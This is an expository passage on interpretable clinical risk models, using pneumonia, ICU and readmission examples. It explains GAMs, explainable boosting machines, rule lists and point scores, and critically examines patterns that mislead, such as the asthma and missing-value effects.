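The researchers next examined three versions of MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The versions cover different periods and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. A healthy blood sodium level is 135–145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rises above that range, as expected. But in all three versions the risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The newest version, MIMIC-IV, shows that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients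 with very high sodium. A hospital that used a model that learned this pattern to decide who gets treated first could put its sickest patients behind milder cases.

For creatinine, the reversal became stronger over time. In MIMIC-IV, risk peaks at 3–5 mg/dL and drops sharply at higher levels, whereas APACHE II, a standard severity score for intensive care, rates higher creatinine as more dangerous throughout. Use of continuous dialysis rises steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Other anomalies faded, as the effect of blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, shrank and the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though the jump at 80 remained. A model trained on older records can therefore reflect treatment practices that doctors have since dropped.

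Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from the treatment that the sickest now get. The curves cannot establish this, because a treatment that helps at 6 mg/dL may do nothing, or do harm, at 3. The drop in risk could also have causes other than treatment. People on long-term dialysis can live for years with very high creatinine, while a moderate rise may mean that the kidneys have just begun to fail. Selection could also explain a drop, because a patient with extreme sodium may be in intensive care only for that, while one with slightly raised sodium may be there for something deadlier.

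The drops match the treatment records, so treatment is a plausible explanation, but Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proving it would take prospective studies. They add that some jumps may occur because there are few patients in that part of the curve.

### Blanks in the record

Some misleading patterns come from how staff filled in the records. In the MedisGroups data, a value of 0 can mean that staff didn't measure something or assumed it was normal. Most patients have their blood urea nitrogen recorded as 0, and the model predicts a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues, who built the model, suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

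The 0 therefore carries information about what a doctor thought of the patient. Lasko and colleagues call this informative missingness. It improves predictions as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, but it can become unsafe when they don't. If a crowded emergency department skipped the test for a very sick patient, the model would lower her predicted risk because the result was missing.

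In the data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. The model's risk curve is high for rates of 10–30 and 125–200 but nearly flat from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes every normal heart rate. Staff had apparently entered 0 for all patients in that range.

If a hospital connected this model to its heart monitors, most patients would have heart rates that no training patient had. The curve would still return a number for them, without any training data to support it. Testing on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those records use the same code. Caruana and colleagues found it because the graph looked odd, which is a success for a readable model. They also had to look at the data, since the curve alone does not show how many patients each part is based on. For actual use, they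 would show a histogram of the patients with each graph.

The timing of a measurement can also matter. Lengerich and colleagues report that their MedisGroups data come from the first 48 hours in hospital. By the second day, a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level may already reflect treatment, and a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient would not have those values yet. Lasko and colleagues warn that any information from after the moment of prediction can leak clues about the outcome into the training data. A risk curve for blood pressure does not show when staff took the readings, so a clinician would have to check the documentation.

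## How interpretable risk models are built

The curves for creatinine and heart rate in the pneumonia data come from generalized additive models (GAMs), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the late 1980s. Machine-learning researchers later fitted more detailed curves and added terms for pairs of variables. Other interpretable models are much smaller, such as a short list of rules or a score that a doctor can add up by hand. The asthma pattern is easy to see in some of these models but absent from others.

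### From straight lines to curves

A GAM for the risk of death has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

- y is the outcome, 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient lived. E[y] is its expected value, which for such an outcome is the probability of death.
- g is the link function, which converts the probability to the scale on which the effects add up. Here it is the log odds.
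- β₀ is the baseline, which is the same for every patient.
- x₁ to xₚ are the patient's values for the p variables. The pneumonia data have 46.
- Each f is the risk curve of one variable. It takes the patient's value and returns the amount to add to the log odds.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line, which suits some variables badly. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk is low at body temperatures of 36–40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. Any sloping line would assign either very cold or very feverish patients a lower risk than patients with a normal temperature.

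In the 1990s, researchers had medical experts divide each measurement into ranges, such as ten for age, and used logistic regression to give each range its own weight. When Caruana and colleagues used the experts' ranges in their newer model, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which suggests that the fitted curves contain useful detail that the ranges miss.

A GAM still assumes that each variable has the same effect whatever the patient's other values are. Cancer breaks this assumption in the pneumonia data. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest and then declines. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding terms for selected pairs of variables, and named the result the GA2M:

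g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum covers only the selected pairs. Each fᵢⱼ returns an amount for a combination of two values, such as being 30 and having cancer. Lou and colleagues stop at pairs because people can still read a term with two variables as a heat map.

Under this limit, a GA2M can only approximate an effect that depends on three variables at once. Caruana gives parity as the extreme case. If patients died when they had exactly one or all three of three findings, and survived otherwise, no single finding or pair would carry any information about the outcome, and a GA2M could learn nothing. Real diseases are unlikely to follow such a rule.

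The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GA2M fitted with boosted trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first EBM implementation as part of an open-source Python package.

### Fitting the curves

The first step in fitting is to sort the values of each continuous variable into bins. Lou and colleagues use 256 bins with about the same number of patients in each. The computer can then store each value in a single byte and only needs to consider cuts between bins. They found that binning rarely makes the model less accurate. With 9,847 training patients, each bin for a finely measured variable would hold about 38 patients. Age has fewer than 256 values in the data, so each year can keep its own bin.

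The model then learns the curves by boosting, which means adding many small corrections in sequence. Every pneumonia patient starts with predicted log odds of death of −2.1, which corresponds to the overall death rate of 10.86%. Suppose the program starts with age, and 16% of patients over 70 died compared with 5% of the rest (these rates are invented). A decision tree with a single cut at 70 could match both rates in one step by adding 0.45 to the log odds of the older patients and subtracting 0.84 from those of the younger ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program makes only a hundredth of each correction, so it adds 0.0045 and subtracts 0.0084.

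It then calculates how far the new predictions are from the outcomes and fits another small tree to these errors, using only temperature. After fitting a tree for every variable, it returns to age and repeats the cycle until further trees no longer help. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study of multiple sclerosis that used an EBM, the learning rate is so low that the order of the variables doesn't matter.

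The small steps also help with correlated variables. Older patients tend to have more diseases, so age and the number of diseases partly explain the same deaths. If the model fitted age fully before the number of diseases, it would attribute to age all the deaths that the two explain equally well. Alternating between them in tiny steps splits the effect instead. But the same process could split a treatment effect between asthma and a related variable such as wheezing, and then neither effect would look very large.

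Each tree for age is a step function of age, and so is their sum. After training, the program can therefore replace all the trees for a variable with a table of one number per bin. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) states that accurate GAMs of this kind need millions of trees for each curve. The model is still readable because no tree in this stage uses more than one variable.

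Ordinary boosted trees can leave out a variable that doesn't improve predictions. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns from each variable in turn, so it has at least one curve for every variable, however unimportant.

Caruana and colleagues fitted the model 100 times, each time on a random resample of the training patients, a method called bagging. They averaged the 100 curves, which reduces overfitting, and drew error bars one standard deviation either side of the average. The bars are wide above age 90, where there are few patients, and the apparent drop in risk after age 100 is small enough to be due to chance.

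Error bars don't help detect the problem with the asthma pattern. Asthmatics got the same unusual care in every resample, so all 100 fits can show asthma lowering the risk.

### Choosing the pairs

The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs. Fitting a full term for each pair would be slow and would leave far too many heat maps to read. Lou and colleagues developed a method called FAST to rank the pairs by how much each could improve the finished curves:

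1. Keep the single-variable curves fixed and calculate each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.
2. For one pair of variables, place a cut on each, which divides the patients into four groups.
3. Use the average residual of each group as the prediction for everyone in it, and add up the squared errors that remain.
4. Try every combination of cuts, keep the one with the smallest total, and go on to the next pair.

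The total in step 3 is the residual sum of squares:

RSS = Σ (Rₖ − Tₖ)²

Rₖ is the residual of patient k, and Tₖ is the average residual of that patient's group. The pairs with the lowest RSS rank first.

These invented average residuals show what FAST looks for, with 100 patients in each group:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 or under | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Over 70 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

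Patients over 70 have an average residual of zero, and so do patients with cancer, so changing the age curve or the weight on cancer would not help. But the model underestimates risk for younger patients with cancer and overestimates it for older patients with cancer. Predicting each group's average residual lowers the residual sum of squares (RSS) by 400 × 0.05² = 1. For a pair of features with no interaction, all four group averages would be close to zero and the RSS would barely fall.

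Lou and colleagues used eight bins per variable for this search in their experiments, which allows at most 49 combinations of cuts for a pair. FAST keeps running totals of the residuals and patient counts in the bins, so it can score a combination without going through the patients again. On an artificial problem with 10,000 data points, ranking the pairs took about 10 seconds, including building the additive model. A rival method that Lou and colleagues thought was probably the most accurate available took almost a week.

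FAST ranks interactions well but not perfectly. The artificial problem contained 11 true interactions, and FAST ranked ten of them at the top but placed a false pair above the eleventh. In a harder test with 100 variables, it needed a million data points or more to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. With fewer than 10,000 pneumonia patients, FAST probably finds strong interactions but could easily miss one between asthma and an uncommon finding.

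Caruana (2020), in *Explanation & Interpretability*, lets the user choose how many pairs of variables to keep. For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation, testing different numbers on patients left out of the fitting. They kept 10 pairs, which with the 46 single variables make 56 terms.

The program then boosts the chosen pairs in rotation, while the single-variable curves stay fixed. Each tree cuts one variable and then cuts the other separately on each side of that cut. An ordinary tree, which picks its cuts one at a time, would not work here because the curves have already captured what a single variable can explain, so no first cut looks better than chance.

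Correlated variables can also produce false pairs. Lou and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant variable strongly correlated with one from a true pair. FAST selected a false pair containing the irrelevant variable, but the false pair's weight shrank quickly during boosting because the true pair explained the residuals better. This presumably works only if the true pair is also selected.

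### Centring

At this point the height of each curve is arbitrary, because adding 5 to the whole age curve and subtracting 5 from the whole temperature curve would leave every prediction the same. To set the heights, the program subtracts from each curve its average over the training patients and adds that average to β₀. Zero on a graph then means an average contribution, and values above zero raise the predicted risk.

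The graph for asthma has two points. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and having it lowers the log odds by 0.22. After centring, patients with asthma get −0.198 and everyone else gets +0.022.

Caruana and colleagues say that centring allows an editor to remove any curve without biasing the predictions. This is true of the average log odds but only approximately true of the average probability, because the conversion from log odds to probability is nonlinear. Suppose a model has a baseline of −2.1 and a single term, which adds 1.5 to the log odds for half the patients and subtracts 1.5 for the other half. Removing the term lowers the average predicted risk from 19% to 10.9%. If the term adds or subtracts only 0.1, removing it changes the average risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An editor can delete a small term such as asthma without changing the baseline, but should recalculate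 the baseline after deleting a large one.

Centred curves are also easy to examine one at a time, so *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gives single curves to GPT-4, a large language model. When asked for surprising patterns in a pneumonia model's creatinine curve, GPT-4 identified the drop in risk above about 5.0 and a second drop after about 10.4.

### Adding up one patient

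An 86-year-old woman with asthma comes to hospital with pneumonia and a temperature above 41.5°C. If all her other values contribute nothing, her sum looks like this:

| Term | Log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.10 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.97 |

Log odds of −0.97 correspond to a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.97), or about 27%. Without the asthma term, the sum is −0.75 and the risk is about 32%. The same term would lower an average patient's risk from 10.9% to 8.9%.

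The sum is only an illustration, because its values come from different fits, and in a single model each term would depend on the others. The figures for age and fever are from Caruana and colleagues, who say that such a fever adds a full point or more. They plot the asthma term but don't give its value. The −0.22 corresponds to the 20% lower odds that Lengerich and colleagues found when they reanalysed the data.

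A black-box model might give this patient the same 27%, but a doctor would not see that asthma had lowered it.

### Splines, trees and neural networks

A GAM can use several kinds of curve. The choice makes little difference for asthma, which a patient either has or doesn't have, because any method can fit a graph with two points. It matters a lot for measurements such as age and creatinine, where the curves can hide real jumps in risk or show false ones.

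The traditional choice is the spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined end to end. Fitting a spline balances closeness to the data against smoothness, and gives error bars with a better theoretical basis than those from bagging. Caruana and colleagues fitted splines to the pneumonia data and got the broad trends right, such as risk rising with age and with fevers above 40°C. But the splines missed details of the age curve that boosted trees had found, and their accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

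A spline turns sudden changes into gentle slopes, so it smooths away useful clues such as a jump in risk at a round number where doctors start a treatment. Smoothing can also hide an error without fixing it. Caruana reports that when he smoothed the age curve in a GA2M, the drop in risk after age 100 disappeared from the curve, which made the problem look solved. But smoothing a curve can push its details into the pair terms, where they are harder to spot. He recommends an explicit constraint that risk must not fall with age.

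Boosted trees have the opposite weakness, because they can fit jumps that are noise as well as jumps that are real. The pneumonia model in *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) predicts about the same risk for patients over 100 as for patients 30 years younger. Wang and colleagues found the same drop in two black-box models trained on the data, where it was harder to detect than in the GAM. The GAM also has the unexplained jump at about age 86, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that predicted risk rises by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87.

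Agarwal and colleagues introduced neural additive models, which use a separate small neural network for each variable and add up the outputs. The networks train together, but each receives only its own variable, so people can plot its output as a curve. Standard networks tend to learn smooth curves. To show this, Agarwal and colleagues made a dataset with 100 evenly spaced values and gave each value its own random probability of the outcome. After 10,000 rounds of training, a standard network still fit a fairly smooth curve, even though the probability jumped between neighboring values.

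Their solution was a different type of unit, the ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here w and b are numbers that the network learns, and f is a simple function that turns the result into the unit's output. Because w is in an exponent, a small change in it makes the slope much steeper, so the curve can jump. ExU networks fitted the random probabilities much better. In ordinary data, this flexibility risks fitting noise, so Agarwal and colleagues limit it with several methods, such as switching off random units during training.

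Agarwal and colleagues also trained models with and without ExU units on intensive-care records. The curves with ExU units were much more jagged, but the two models predicted about equally well, so a test score may not be enough to tell whether a jump in a curve is real. They therefore train several networks for each variable and plot all the curves together, so a reader can see where they differ. The curves differ most where there are few patients.

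Neural additive models can also form part of a larger network. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach to build a model from data on more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients. It separately estimates the risk of death without treatment and the benefit of each treatment. In their model, anticoagulants help less as a marker of inflammation rises, while steroids help slightly more.

A pneumonia model of this type could in principle show that asthma raises a patient's risk and that intensive care lowers it. The model would need data on which patients received intensive care, which the MedisGroups variables don't include. Its estimate of the effect of intensive care would also depend on the same assumptions as any other treatment effect estimated from ordinary records.

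*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) combines trees with the training methods of neural networks. Each tree starts with a weighted mixture of all the variables, and training gradually concentrates the weight on one variable, or on two in the version with pairs. Training therefore also selects the pairs, so FAST is not needed. Afterwards, the program moves any part of a pair term that a single-variable curve could express into that curve, so that the heat maps contain only true interactions.

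NODE-GAM can learn sudden jumps, as an EBM can. It trains a single model, which takes less computation than training an ensemble of neural additive models, but a single fit can't provide error bars based on the variation between repeated fits. Chang and colleagues found that splines, EBMs and NODE-GAM performed similarly on medium-sized datasets, so the poor result for splines on the pneumonia data may not be typical.

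The EBM is still the usual reference point. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) proposes incremental enhancements to it and describes it as completely interpretable. That description is fair in the sense that every prediction is an exact sum of visible terms, but it overstates how well a person can understand the whole model, which might have hundreds of curves.

### Rule lists

Some methods make the model small from the start. Rudin and colleagues write the general aim as a single objective:

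minimise average loss + C × interpretability penalty

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, the penalty measures how hard the model is to read, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a simpler model. The designer can also set strict limits, such as a maximum number of variables.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The first rule that fits a patient determines the prediction, and a default at the end covers everyone else. The rules in the 1990s pneumonia project, by contrast, had no fixed order. CORELS, a program for learning rule lists, minimizes the share of patients misclassified plus a penalty of C for each rule. With C at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of patients. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better.

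An invented list shows what asthma could do in such a model:

1. If systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has asthma, predict low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is over 85 or has a temperature above 41.5°C, predict high risk.
4. Otherwise, predict low risk.

This list would classify the 86-year-old asthmatic with a high fever as low-risk. In the GAM, asthma subtracted 0.22 from the 1.35 that her age and fever had added, but in the list it overrides both. This makes the error more harmful, but also much easier to notice. If rules 2 and 3 were swapped, she would be classified as high-risk. The asthma rule would then have no effect, since everyone who reached it would be classified as low-risk anyway, and the penalty would remove it.

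Whether an asthma rule appears also depends on how heavily training penalizes missed deaths relative to false predictions of death. If the two errors are weighted equally, the best prediction for any group with a death rate below 50% is survival. About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so a modest reduction in risk rarely moves a group from above 50% to below it, and the asthma pattern would probably disappear.

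If a missed death is weighted 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold for high risk falls to 1 in 31, or 3.2%. A group of patients with a 3.5% risk without asthma would then be classed as high-risk, but the same group with asthma would have a 2.8% risk and be classed as low-risk, so an asthma rule could improve the model enough to justify including it. The higher penalty for missed deaths is meant to protect patients, but it also makes this dangerous rule more likely to appear.

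### Point scores

Doctors are more used to point scores such as CURB-65. Researchers have often made these by fitting a logistic regression and rounding the weights to whole numbers, which can make the score much less accurate. Ten weights of 0.3 would all round to zero, although together they would add 3 to the log odds of a patient with all ten findings.

RiskSLIM, which Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed, searches for the best whole-number weights directly. It minimises

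(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b₀ + b·xᵢ))) + C × (number of non-zero weights)

Here n is the number of patients, and yᵢ is +1 if patient i died and −1 if the patient lived. The inner brackets contain the patient's score, which is the baseline b₀ plus the points for each finding. The first term is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It is small when the model gives high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The second term adds a fixed penalty for each variable in the score. Every weight must be a whole number in a set range, such as −5 to 5.

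With 46 variables and 11 possible values for each weight, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible scores, too many for RiskSLIM to try one by one. Instead, it uses simple lower bounds on the loss to rule out large groups of scores at once. If it finishes, which can take a long time, it has proved that no allowed score does better on the objective.

FasterRisk, by Jiachang Liu, Chudi Zhong and colleagues, gives up this proof to save time. It allows at most k variables and also chooses a multiplier m, which sets how much a point is worth:

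minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b₀ + b·xᵢ)/m))

The program first finds a good small model with decimal weights by adding variables one at a time and keeping several promising candidates at each stage. It then swaps variables in and out to collect other small models that are nearly as good. Finally, it scales each model's weights by different multipliers and rounds them to whole numbers while keeping the loss low. Users get a set of scores to choose from, so a doctor who dislikes a score that treats asthma as lowering risk can look for one that doesn't.

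In RiskSLIM, each point is worth 1 on the log-odds scale. Asthma's effect is −0.22, much closer to 0 points than to −1, so the score would probably omit it. In FasterRisk, with a multiplier of 4, a point is worth 0.25, so asthma could appear on the score sheet as −1 point, which would make the error very easy to see.

However, the score would include asthma only if it improved the predictions enough. If one patient in ten has asthma and it lowers the odds of death by 20%, including it reduces the average logistic loss by only about 0.0002, from roughly 0.34. Any C above 0.0002 would therefore exclude it. A score limited to five or ten variables would use stronger predictors instead, such as blood pressure and age.

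Leaving asthma out of a score, as the Pneumonia Severity Index does, is safer than counting it in the patient's favour, but it doesn't correct for the care that asthmatics got. If the score still includes wheezing, that item may make patients look somewhat safer for the same reason, and a doctor reading the score would see nothing about asthma to question. If the Pittsburgh team had started with a ten-item score instead of some 200 rules, it might never have learned that its records made asthmatics look safe. Hospitals that want a short bedside score would therefore benefit from first fitting a full GAM to the same records and reading its curves.

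## Predicting readmission with thousands of variables

Hospitals predict readmission with tools ranging from four-item scores to models with thousands of variables. In the United States, much of the interest comes from Medicare's payment cuts for readmissions, which CMS caps at 3% of a hospital's base payments for inpatient care. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, are losing money in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from 78% the year before. Most of the cuts are small. For fiscal 2026, preliminary figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* showed 70.1% of hospitals losing less than 1% and 8.1% losing 1% or more. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026) adds readmissions after sepsis to the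 calculation from fiscal 2030.

### Why readmission is hard to predict

Some readmissions are planned, such as a return for the next round of chemotherapy. CMS excludes some planned readmissions from its count, but a model trained on all readmissions will learn to predict those too.

Some patients are readmitted despite good care. *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* cites estimates that 9% to 59% of unplanned readmissions are preventable. The range is so wide that researchers probably disagree about what "preventable" means. A model could predict readmissions accurately and still flag many patients whose readmission the hospital can't prevent.

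Much of what affects readmission also happens after discharge. Hospital records may not show whether a patient has help at home, can afford the medicines or attends the follow-up appointment.

Patients who die at home are not readmitted, so a low predicted risk of readmission doesn't mean that a patient is safe to send home. Caruana and colleagues give these deaths as one reason why age affects readmission less than it affects death from pneumonia.

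### The LACE and HOSPITAL scores

LACE predicts death or unplanned readmission after discharge, which avoids that last problem. It adds up points for the length of stay, whether the admission was acute, the patient's other diseases, and visits to the emergency department in the previous six months. Hospitals commonly treat 10 points or more as high risk.

The HOSPITAL score has seven items: low haemoglobin at discharge, discharge from an oncology service, low sodium at discharge, a procedure during the stay, an urgent admission, number of admissions in the last 12 months, and length of stay. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* lists the points for a simplified version. Low haemoglobin, low sodium and an urgent admission count 1 point each, an oncology discharge counts 2, and more than five earlier admissions count 5. Patients without a blood test get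 the same 0 points as patients with a normal result, much like the blanks in the pneumonia data.

The LACE and HOSPITAL scores rank patients moderately well at best. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* gives an AUC of 0.684 for LACE. Donzé, Williams and colleagues tested HOSPITAL on 117,065 patients and found an AUC of 0.72 (*International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, 2016). They counted only potentially avoidable readmissions, which followed 9.7% of discharges, while readmissions of any kind followed 14.5%.

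*Simplification of the HOSPITAL score for predicting 30-day readmissions* reports that the simplified version has an AUC of 0.69 on the same patients. It also calls the version's overall accuracy "very good" because its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.08. Lower is better, but giving every patient the same 9.7% risk would score 0.097 × 0.903, or about 0.088, so the simplified version is only slightly better than that on this measure.

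*Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* shows how an index with moderate performance can miss most readmissions. Among 127,550 patients in Singapore, 18.4% of those with a LACE score of 10 or more had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. But the low-scoring group was more than five times as big, so a hospital that followed up only high-scoring patients would have missed about 59% of the readmissions.

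The scores can do much worse in a narrower group. *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* found an AUC of 0.59 for both. At 16 points, the study's preferred cut-off for LACE, the score identified only 8.6% of the older patients who were readmitted.

Hospitals can also use a score built into their records software. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes how Duke Health introduced one from the software company Epic in 2017 to reduce unplanned readmissions.

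### A model with 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues wanted to show that a GA2M could use far more of the patient record and remain readable. Their data, from a large hospital, had 3,956 variables per patient, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Of these patients, 8.91% were readmitted within 30 days. Fitting the model to ten resamples of the training patients took two to three days in total on a cluster of ten computers.

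The finished model has 4,456 terms. If every variable has its own curve, the other 500 terms are pairs of variables, chosen from about 7.8 million possible pairs. The model ranked patients about as well as the best black-box model in the comparison. Reading it at one minute per term would take 74 hours, compared with less than an hour for the 56 terms of the pneumonia model.

Caruana and colleagues didn't try to read it all. They looked at the model's predictions for three patients instead, and for each patient they showed the six terms that raised the risk most. The numbers are what each term adds to the log odds:

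| Frequent inpatient (predicted risk 93.3%) | Chemotherapy patient (92.6%) | Typical patient (8.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 inpatient visits ever: 0.314 | Prednisone: 0.333 | Endometrial carcinoma: 0.070 |
| 19 in the last 12 months: 0.302 | Etoposide: 0.314 | Malignant adenomatous neoplasm: 0.030 |
| 10 in the last 6 months: 0.278 | Mesna: 0.254 | Clonazepam: 0.025 |
| 4 in the last 3 months: 0.214 | Doxorubicin: 0.245 | Haematocrit test: 0.025 |
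| Amoxicillin: 0.199 | Dexamethasone: 0.210 | Intraductal carcinoma of the breast: 0.024 |
| Verapamil: 0.187 | Ondansetron: 0.183 | Outpatient visits: 0.022 |
| **Sum: 1.49** | **Sum: 1.54** | **Sum: 0.20** |

The frequent inpatient's case mainly shows that someone who keeps coming back will probably come back again. The four visit counts overlap, since a stay last month counts in all of them. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the two drugs were for a persistent infection and probably heart disease, which may explain the visits.

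However, the six terms explain only a small part of this prediction. Starting from the base rate of 8.91%, they would raise the risk to about 30%. The other 4,450 terms take it from 30% to 93%. The list shows the largest terms first, so none of the others can add more than verapamil's 0.187, and at least 19 of them must have raised the risk. The paper acknowledges that six terms can't fully explain the prediction.

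The chemotherapy patient's list consists entirely of drugs from the last hospital stay. Caruana and colleagues take the doses as a sign that the cancer may not be responding well to treatment. Another possibility is that the patient's next round of chemotherapy was already booked. The authors describe the outcome as readmission for any cause and don't mention excluding planned returns. If the model did learn to predict scheduled treatment, its prediction could be perfectly accurate and of no use to a hospital trying to prevent readmissions. Nothing in the six graphs would tell a reader which explanation is right. (The authors also say that the six terms triple the odds of readmission, but adding 1.54 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 4.7.)

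The six listed terms together raise the typical patient's log odds by 0.20, yet her predicted risk is slightly below the base rate. The unlisted terms must therefore lower her log odds by about 0.22 in total, as much as asthma does in the pneumonia data, and they could include an unsafe pattern.

One of her terms also shows how easily people misread a label. Caruana and colleagues describe the variable "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", a cancer of glandular tissue, as a benign abdominal tumour. They then describe her as a patient whose cancers respond well to treatment if caught early. The mistake doesn't affect the prediction, but it makes her sound healthier than her record indicates. The team included an author from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital and had time to check the text, while a doctor reading such a list at discharge might have a minute or two.

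The number attached to the label is also unclear, because the paper doesn't define what it measures. Her value is 3, on a graph that runs to 40. The number may be how many times the doctors' notes mention the diagnosis, in which case it might include mentions of a tumour that a doctor suspected and then ruled out.

### Sorting the terms

For models with fewer than about 50 terms, Caruana and colleagues recommend showing all the terms in the order doctors are used to, with related findings together. For models with thousands of terms, they accept that experts can't examine every term carefully and suggest putting the most important ones first. This works well for understanding what drives most predictions, because usually only a few terms matter much.

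It works less well for finding unsafe patterns, and the result depends on how the program measures importance. The authors list three measures and prefer a combination of them:

- **The drop in AUC when the program removes the term.** This puts rare patterns near the bottom, however dangerous they are. Overlapping variables also rank too low, because the model can lose the six-month visit count and still have the three-month and twelve-month counts.
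- **How well the term predicts by itself.** This deals with the overlap but still puts rare conditions near the bottom.
- **The most that the term can add or subtract for any patient.** This can bring a rare but strong pattern to the top. It can also bring up noise.

The third measure is the most useful for safety. When a doctor is deciding whether to send a patient home, it would make sense to start with the terms that lower the predicted risk most, since those could wrongly reassure the doctor.

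Sorting is simpler for a single patient, because each term contributes one number. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient. That makes a single prediction much easier to check, but checking the whole model this way is slow. If an unsafe pattern affects one patient in a thousand, a reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen patients has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

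The three lists contain 18 terms, or 0.4% of the model. Caruana and colleagues discuss a few others, such as age, but they report no unsafe pattern in the readmission model and no correction to it, so the case doesn't test whether people can find errors by reading such a model. They go well beyond what they tried when they state that people can fully "understand" its predictions, for individual patients and for the model as a whole. Researchers in Münster later had clinicians inspect a much smaller model that predicts readmission to intensive care.

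### Patterns that need local knowledge

A reader who finds an odd curve may still need to know the hospital to interpret it. In the model from Caruana and colleagues, babies up to two months old have a lower risk of readmission than older infants. The age curve subtracts 0.04 from their log odds, then rises slightly above zero from 3 to 15 months, and doesn't reach that level again until age 45.

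Babies born in this hospital count as patients from birth, so most of the youngest patients discharged are probably healthy newborns going home, which would help explain their low risk of readmission. According to the paper, the hospital also would not have released a newborn who was at risk. The low risk therefore depends partly on the doctors' caution, and a hospital that used it as a reason to send newborns home earlier would be repeating the asthma mistake.

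The curve could also mislead doctors about a six-week-old who comes in with an infection, because it gives her the same reduction as a healthy newborn. The effect here is tiny, because subtracting 0.04 lowers a risk of 8.9% to 8.6%. Other terms, such as her test results, may offset it.

A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in the last year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and get their regular care as outpatients. Someone who didn't know the hospital might take the pattern for an error, since people who need that much care are usually very ill. The paper says these patients come once or twice a week, which would make only 52 to 104 visits a year. Dialysis in a clinic is usually done three times a week, or 156 times a year, so the explanation fits the graph better than the paper's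 own figure suggests.

As with asthma, the danger depends on how the hospital uses the model. If nurses use it to decide whom to phone after discharge, it may be reasonable to give lower priority to patients whom staff already see three times a week. But managers who use it to decide whose outpatient visits to cut could take away the care that keeps these patients out of hospital.

### More recent readmission models

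Papers on readmission now often call black-box models "interpretable" when they come with post hoc explanations. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) adds medical knowledge, such as each disease's category, to hospital records and trains a large ensemble of boosted trees on the result. The model reaches an AUC of 0.743. The paper calls it interpretable because an analysis shows which groups of variables matter most, although nobody could read the trees themselves. Almeida, Moreno and Barata (2025), in *Prediction of 30-day hospital readmission with clinical notes and EHR information*, reached an AUC of 0.72 on the same database with a neural network that also used doctors' notes, though the two papers may have selected different patients.

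*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) also uses boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.696. When a patient's predicted risk is at least 22.9%, staff see a SHAP chart of the main factors and a suggested response. A high creatinine level, for instance, would prompt a referral to a kidney specialist. This assumes that a variable that raises the prediction is a problem worth treating, which can't be established from the model's predictions. The paper describes its results as consistent with Caruana and colleagues' finding that intelligible models can match black-box ones, but its own model is a black box, so the results can't support that finding.

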